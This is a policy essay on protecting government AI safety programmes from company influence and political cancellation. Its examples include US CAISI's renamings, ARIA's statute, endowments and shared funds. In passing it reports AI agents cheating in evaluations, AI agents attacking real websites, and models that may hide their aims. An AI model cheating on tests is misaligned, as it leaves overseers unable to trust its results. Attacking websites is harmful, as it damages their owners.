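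Suppose a company's safety policy is to delay releasing a model that can complete at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A government laboratory measures 45%, and the company releases the model. Nobody interfered with the test, but the company chose the threshold. If elected politicians had set it at 30%, the same result would have delayed the release.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger case that companies have filled a gap left by governments than that they have captured a public programme. If a government sets no pass mark, companies choose their own, whether or not they lobbied to do so. Finding out whether companies changed AI Forge's priorities would require comparing the list of priorities before and after the workshop and identifying who asked for each change. DARPA revises the list every six months, so it could easily publish proposed changes with the names of those who suggested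 them.

### Protecting a programme's independence

Governments can keep a donor from choosing the research by pooling its money with that of other funders. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked this way since 1980. The American environmental regulator and the car industry each provide about half of its core funding, and an independent board oversees its research on air pollution. Industry funding did not stop the institute from publishing a reanalysis in 2000 that confirmed death rates were higher in American cities with more fine-particle pollution, a finding that supported stricter limits.

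The Alignment Project already pools its funding, but its donors are public. Blind funding would hide their identities from researchers and reviewers, but with so few frontier companies, people could probably guess, and secrecy would make it harder for the public to check for conflicts of interest. A compulsory levy would be better. If every frontier company had to pay, none could punish a critical study by withdrawing its money, so there would be no need to hide who the funders are. The tax on AI chips that Charles Jones has suggested could serve as this levy.

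A legal right to test models would deal with the fear of losing access. In the earlier example, the 25% chance of exclusion would fall to almost nothing, and so would the reason to soften the report. The law would have to specify which models it covered, how long before release testers must receive them, and whether testers could examine their internal workings. A company could still answer questions slowly and send only what the law required, so voluntary cooperation would remain useful for anything beyond that. Britain would also find it harder than America to enforce such a right, because most frontier companies are American.

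Access does the public little good if the company can suppress the result. In 1990 Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, finished a study for the drug company Boots and found that cheaper thyroid drugs worked as well as the company's own. Her contract let Boots block publication, and the paper didn't appear until 1997. A testing agreement could give an AI company 30 days to correct errors and fix security holes, but no power to stop publication after that.

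Some results would have to stay secret because they would help attackers. The testing centres could still publish a list of every evaluation, with the developer's name, the date and a broad result, and add details when it was safe. Outsiders could then look for suspicious gaps in the details. Suppose a centre has done 40 evaluations, half of them unfavourable, and publishes details of only ten, all favourable. If it had chosen the ten at random, the chance that all would be favourable would be about one in 4,600. The centre would have to explain its selection, though there might be an innocent reason, such as flaws that companies had not yet fixed.

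Outside boards help only if their members are independent. Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter both sit on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The government lists Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and he also joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Excluding everyone with such ties would shut out much of the field's expertise, so the advisory board could instead publish its members' interests and keep them out of decisions that affect their own companies. It could also include people who would be harmed by an accident, such as hospital managers or the owners of websites that AI agents have attacked.

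Several independent funders offer some protection if one programme gives in to pressure from companies. If each of three funders independently has a 20% chance of dropping a subject that companies dislike, the chance that all three drop it is 0.8%. That chance rises towards 20% if they all need access to the same companies' models. A fund that paid only for research on open models would help, because nobody could withdraw the access. Its researchers couldn't test the newest closed models, but they could study subjects that other programmes had avoided.

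Cohen's remedy for the pork barrel was to separate the institutions that do science from those that develop technology, because officials make their sharpest trade-offs within a single budget. At Clinch River, for example, construction took money from research. For AI safety, this is a reason to keep independent testing separate from joint projects with companies. Britain has largely done so by funding the AI Security Institute and the AI Biosecurity Lab separately.

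The American Prospect also concludes from the literature on pork barrels that the best time to settle how an institution should work is at the start. Once a programme is running, the people who benefit from a weak rule will defend it. The Biosecurity Lab has not yet named its scientific advisory committee, so the government could still publish rules on conflicts of interest before it appoints anyone. It could also require the lab to be able to switch to another company's models before the lab spends its first credits.

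## Can a government keep a safety programme steady for a decade?

A new minister can cut a government safety programme's budget, replace its director or change its purpose. Rules that limit companies' influence over the programme don't prevent this, and good researchers consider the risk before they join.

### Why governments abandon good plans

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how a government can have a good reason to announce a plan and later a good reason to abandon it. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it says it will never pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, defending them makes more sense than letting them flood. People foresee this and build anyway. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it can arise even if the government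 is honest and competent.

Kydland and Prescott also discuss patents. A government wants to promise inventors a temporary monopoly to give them a reason to invent. But once an invention exists, everyone else would be better off if the government broke the promise and let them copy it.

A promise of research funding has the same weakness. Suppose that in 2027 a government wants 200 people to specialise in finding hidden aims in AI models, and promises ten years of grants. By 2030 they have spent three years retraining. Ministers could then cut the grants by a third to fund something more popular before an election, and most of the specialists would stay because their new skills are worth less elsewhere. People who foresee this may choose another subject in 2027.

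An engineer who retrains for two years might give up £80,000 in earnings. She would then value a specialist job at £20,000 a year more than her old one, for as long as the programme lasts.

| Yearly chance of cancellation | Chance of lasting five years | Chance of lasting ten years | Expected years in the specialist job | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 8.0 | £160,000 |
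| 5% | 77% | 60% | 5.8 | £115,000 |
| 15% | 44% | 20% | 3.0 | £60,000 |

She should retrain if the yearly risk of cancellation is 5%, but not if it is 15%. Fear of cancellation can also make it more likely, because if few good people apply, the programme achieves little and the next minister has a better reason to end it.

The table uses the same risk of cancellation for every year, but the risk is probably highest after an election. It also counts every cancellation as a loss. Governments sometimes stop a programme because they have learned something, as ARIA did when it dropped an £18 million award, and that isn't time inconsistency. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened, because a minister who only wants the money back can always say that circumstances have changed.

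### Cheap oil and synthetic fuels

Congress created the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980, after two oil crises, to help companies make fuel from coal and shale. The law set production targets equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992, and envisaged spending up to $88 billion. The corporation could guarantee loans and prices, or promise to buy the fuel. Congress made the corporation a separate body with seven-year terms for its directors to keep it steady, and expected it to make awards until 1992.

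President Reagan took office seven months later and chose new directors for the corporation. The average price of oil fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to less than $15 in 1986, so synthetic fuel looked far too expensive. For months in 1984 the corporation had too few directors to make decisions. Congress took back most of the money and closed the corporation in April 1986. By then it had committed roughly $1 billion to a handful of projects, which could supply only a few per cent of the 1987 target.

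Cohen, Noll and colleagues classed the synthetic fuels programme as a failure, and closing the Synthetic Fuels Corporation was probably right. If the government had been bound to spend $88 billion, it would have bought a lot of fuel at prices buyers were unwilling to pay.

The cuts to energy research are harder to defend. Federal spending on it fell by more than half in real terms during the 1980s. Some of that research, such as work on solar cells, was meant to produce benefits over decades, so a few years of cheap oil were a poor measure of its value. In 1981 the government dismissed Denis Hayes, who ran the national solar research institute in Colorado, and cut the institute's budget heavily. Many solar researchers had to find other work.

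AI safety could lose support in the same way. Ministers announced new funding in 2026 after AI agents had attacked real websites. After two years without a serious incident, a finance ministry might decide that the problem had gone away, even if researchers still couldn't tell whether a model had hidden aims.

The Clinch River reactor project had the opposite problem and lasted too long because it had powerful defenders. Small alignment grants have few such defenders, so an alignment programme is more likely to end too early than too late.

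### Three names for the American centre

The American government's centre for testing AI has had three names in three years, but its budget, legal position and place in the government have changed much less.

| | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
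| Parent body | NIST | NIST | NIST |
| Money from Congress | Up to $10m a year | Up to $10m a year | $10m a year |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Main emphasis | The science of AI safety | Security, foreign models and American competitiveness | The same as CAISI |

The first change affected the centre's work. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced it on 3 June 2025, according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Commerce Department told the centre to look for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' AI systems and to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies and went on testing models for dangerous abilities.

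The second change altered less than the first, though it sounds more dramatic. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order announcing "a new era of Super Intelligence", as quoted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

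Much of the earlier work continued through these changes. NIST says the centre remained in the international network of testing institutes and hosted a meeting of its members in San Diego in December 2025. The centre has also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which is a central safety problem. The AI Safety Institute's consortium of about 280 outside organisations dropped "safety" from its name in 2026. NIST kept some of the consortium's earlier work and set up six groups, including one on risks and one on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. However, FedScoop could find no public record of what the consortium had achieved before then.

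The most disruptive changes came in 2026, while the centre was still called CAISI. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

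The ban on publishing wasn't complete. NIST's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and in July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, cited the joint assessment in a letter to Lutnick. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda, even though the administration's AI Action Plan had asked it to study the subject. In June Senator Budd, a Republican, had asked the White House to let the centre publish again, and a letter from his office (2026) praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

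Two former officials told the Associated Press for *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that by November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Both could happen without any change to the centre's official duties.

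The centre's budget has been steady but very small. The British institute's is about eight times as large according to the Associated Press, and almost six times as large according to Transformer. The two probably differ because Transformer includes a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which raises the centre's 2026 figure from $10 million to $15 million. At $1.33 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 8.8 times the lower figure and 5.9 times the higher one.

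Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. The American centre continued testing, and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined in 2024, was still its head of AI safety in July. But when the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. A programme can keep its staff, budget and tests but lose most of its usefulness if nobody is required to consider or publish the results.

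### Britain's new name and an American programme that lapsed

Britain's AI Safety Institute stayed in place when the governing party changed in July 2024. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its alignment research survived the renaming. The institute launched the Alignment Project five months later and has since received more money.

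Neither institute has its own statute. The British one is part of a government department, and a minister could close it without asking Parliament. The British institute's steadier record so far must therefore owe more to political support, which can disappear, than to legal protection.

The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme seems to have ended without anyone having to announce a cancellation. It began in 2023 with about $20 million, including $5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, for university research on keeping AI systems safe in unfamiliar conditions. It took applications in 2023 and early 2024, but apparently has not opened another round. Because the grants lasted up to three years, research continued after the programme stopped accepting proposals, so a count of active projects would have made it look healthier than it was.

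The foundation later helped set up AI Forge, which covers some of the same topics. This sustains work on the subject, but a student who chose it in 2023 because of the first programme could not have known that another would follow.

### Ten years of protection for ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act became law on 24 February 2022. It allows ministers to dissolve ARIA, with Parliament's approval, but not until ten years after that date. Ministers also have little power to tell ARIA what to fund, except on grounds of national security.

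However, the Act doesn't guarantee ARIA any money. A future government could keep it open until 2032 with just enough to pay its staff. A later Parliament could also repeal the Act, since no Parliament can bind its successors. Still, ministers would have to defend a repeal in public debates and win several votes, which is much harder than declining to renew a grant.

The protection also covers the agency rather than any one subject. ARIA's leaders can decide to stop funding AI safety, and Safeguarded AI is due to finish more than four years before the protection runs out. This flexibility is sensible for an agency meant to take risks, but it gives an alignment researcher less security than the ten-year promise suggests.

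### A law for the American centre

Several bills would give the American centre a legal basis. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has made the most progress. It would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill with members of both parties on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action by mid-November.

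The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current figure. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote for the money each year. Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying it was too early to know the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that a House rule also limited the figure to $20 million.

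The law would not last a decade either. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises funding through the 2032 fiscal year, but ends the centre's legal basis five years after enactment. If it were enacted in December 2026, that legal basis would expire in December 2031, three months into the last year of authorised funding.

It also would not have prevented the White House from removing Burns and stopping the reports in 2026. The Commerce Secretary would still choose the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to, and would need a company's consent to publish any information it had supplied.

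The bill would also help by preventing the government from simply abolishing the centre. The White House would have to include the director whenever it brought agencies together to discuss AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Those rights might have mattered during the argument over Mythos and Fable.

A stronger law could give the director a five-year term and require the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation within 90 days, leaving out details that would help attackers. American courts might not enforce a limit on the president's power to dismiss the director. A publication deadline would be easier to defend, and everyone could see if the centre missed it.

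Other proposals differ over what the centre should do. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act in the Senate and the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) in the House would each establish the centre in law. According to Transformer, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license independent auditors.

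A bill introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would largely bypass the centre. It would require testing before release and assign it to the National Security Agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill could give government testing a firmer legal basis while making the present centre less important.

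All these bills lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and that many voters told pollsters AI had influenced their choice. That improves the prospects for some kind of law, though the roundup also reports disagreement over which committees should control the subject. H.R. 9363 is a better starting point than most because its 29 votes came from both parties.

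### Endowments and shared funds

A government can protect research more firmly by giving all the money to an independent charity at the start. Ministers couldn't then cut the budget in year four, because the money would belong to the charity. If the endowment earns 4% a year above inflation, about £535 million would pay for a programme of £66 million a year for ten years, and £1.65 billion would pay for it indefinitely.

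In 1998 Britain set up Nesta, a body supporting science, technology and the arts, with a £250 million endowment from the National Lottery. When a new government closed many public bodies in 2010, it turned Nesta into an independent charity and let it keep the endowment. But Nesta now works mainly on early childhood, healthy living and home energy. An endowment for alignment research could similarly end up funding other work unless its founding document fixed the subject. Its trustees would also not be accountable to voters.

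Finance ministries also dislike endowments because funding them uses up money that could be kept for emergencies. The usual compromise is to commit the full cost of each grant when it is awarded. This gives researchers some security, but a government can still cancel grants that are already under way, as the American government did with more than a thousand National Science Foundation grants in 2025.

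Several countries can share a programme so that no single election decides its future. If one country has a 15% chance of leaving each year, the chance that it is still paying after ten years is 20%. With three such countries deciding independently, the chance that at least one is still paying is 48%. If the yearly chance of leaving is 5%, the figures are 60% for one country and 94% for three. The programme might be much smaller by then, though, and one country's departure could encourage the others to leave.

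A treaty can help, as it has at CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN's members pay according to their national income and have to give notice before they leave. The laboratory carried on after Spain left in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983. The Alignment Project has partners in several countries but no comparable treaty, and its second round of grants has already missed its scheduled date.

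### What if ten years is too long?

There is a serious case against binding governments to a decade-long programme at all. Forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do AI research on their own range from about 2028 to several decades from now. If the early forecasts are right, a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will finish after AI systems have taken over most of the work she trained for. In that case, an endowment that saved half its money for the 2030s would also have missed the years when it could do the most good.

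Research problems may also become obsolete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems. Two of them, stopping a system from cheating on its objective and supervising work that people can't easily check, are still central ten years later. A third, letting a robot experiment without breaking things, has received less attention since language models became the main concern. A government that adopted the list in 2016 would have chosen some lasting problems, but a ten-year contract to build and study cleaning robots would have been a mistake.

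Secure funding and flexible research depend on each other. Suppose, for example, that each year there is a 20% chance that a programme's research problems become obsolete. If it can't change them, it can expect only 3.6 useful years out of ten, even with guaranteed funding. If it chooses new problems every two years, it can expect 7.2.

| | Problems fixed for ten years | Problems revised every two years |
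|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed funding | 3.6 useful years | 7.2 useful years |
| 15% yearly chance of cancellation | 2.1 useful years | 3.3 useful years |

Guaranteeing the funding and allowing the research problems to change have roughly the same benefit on their own, and doing both has roughly twice the benefit of doing either. The calculation assumes that officials choose suitable new problems and that switching takes no time, so the true benefit would be smaller. Revising the problems every few months could easily waste more time than it saved.

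### Secure money and changeable projects

Germany has tried something similar on a large scale. In 2019 its federal and state governments agreed to raise the budgets of their main research organisations, including the Max Planck Society, by 3% a year from 2021 to 2030. The organisations decide what to study. The agreement has outlasted changes of government, but it didn't protect the organisations from inflation, which reached almost 7% in 2022.

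The newer AI programmes each have part of this arrangement. ARIA has legal protection and has changed Safeguarded AI substantially, but its budget isn't guaranteed. AI Forge revises its problems every six months, but no one has promised that it will still exist in five years.

A government that wanted both steady funding and the freedom to change course could guarantee, say, £600 million over ten years and review the projects every two years. The reviewers could stop any project and move its money to another safety problem, but they couldn't return it to the treasury. If AI systems began to do most AI research in 2029, the programme should be able to spend the remaining money within two years, perhaps on computing and independent checks instead of new doctoral students. If progress slowed, it could spread the money out.

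The agreement would also need a way to end, because changing the projects can't rescue every programme. Synthetic fuels would have been a poor use of money whichever projects officials chose. Parliament could require a vote before the whole programme is stopped early, held after an independent review has published its reasons, and a year's notice for researchers. A minister could still close a bad programme, but couldn't do it quietly to balance one year's budget.

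Guaranteeing people's jobs may work better than guaranteeing particular projects. The engineer in the earlier example worried about losing her income after retraining, not about working on the same problem for ten years. With a seven-year contract, she could abandon a monitor that no longer worked on new models without losing her job. She would also have less reason to hide its failure from reviewers.
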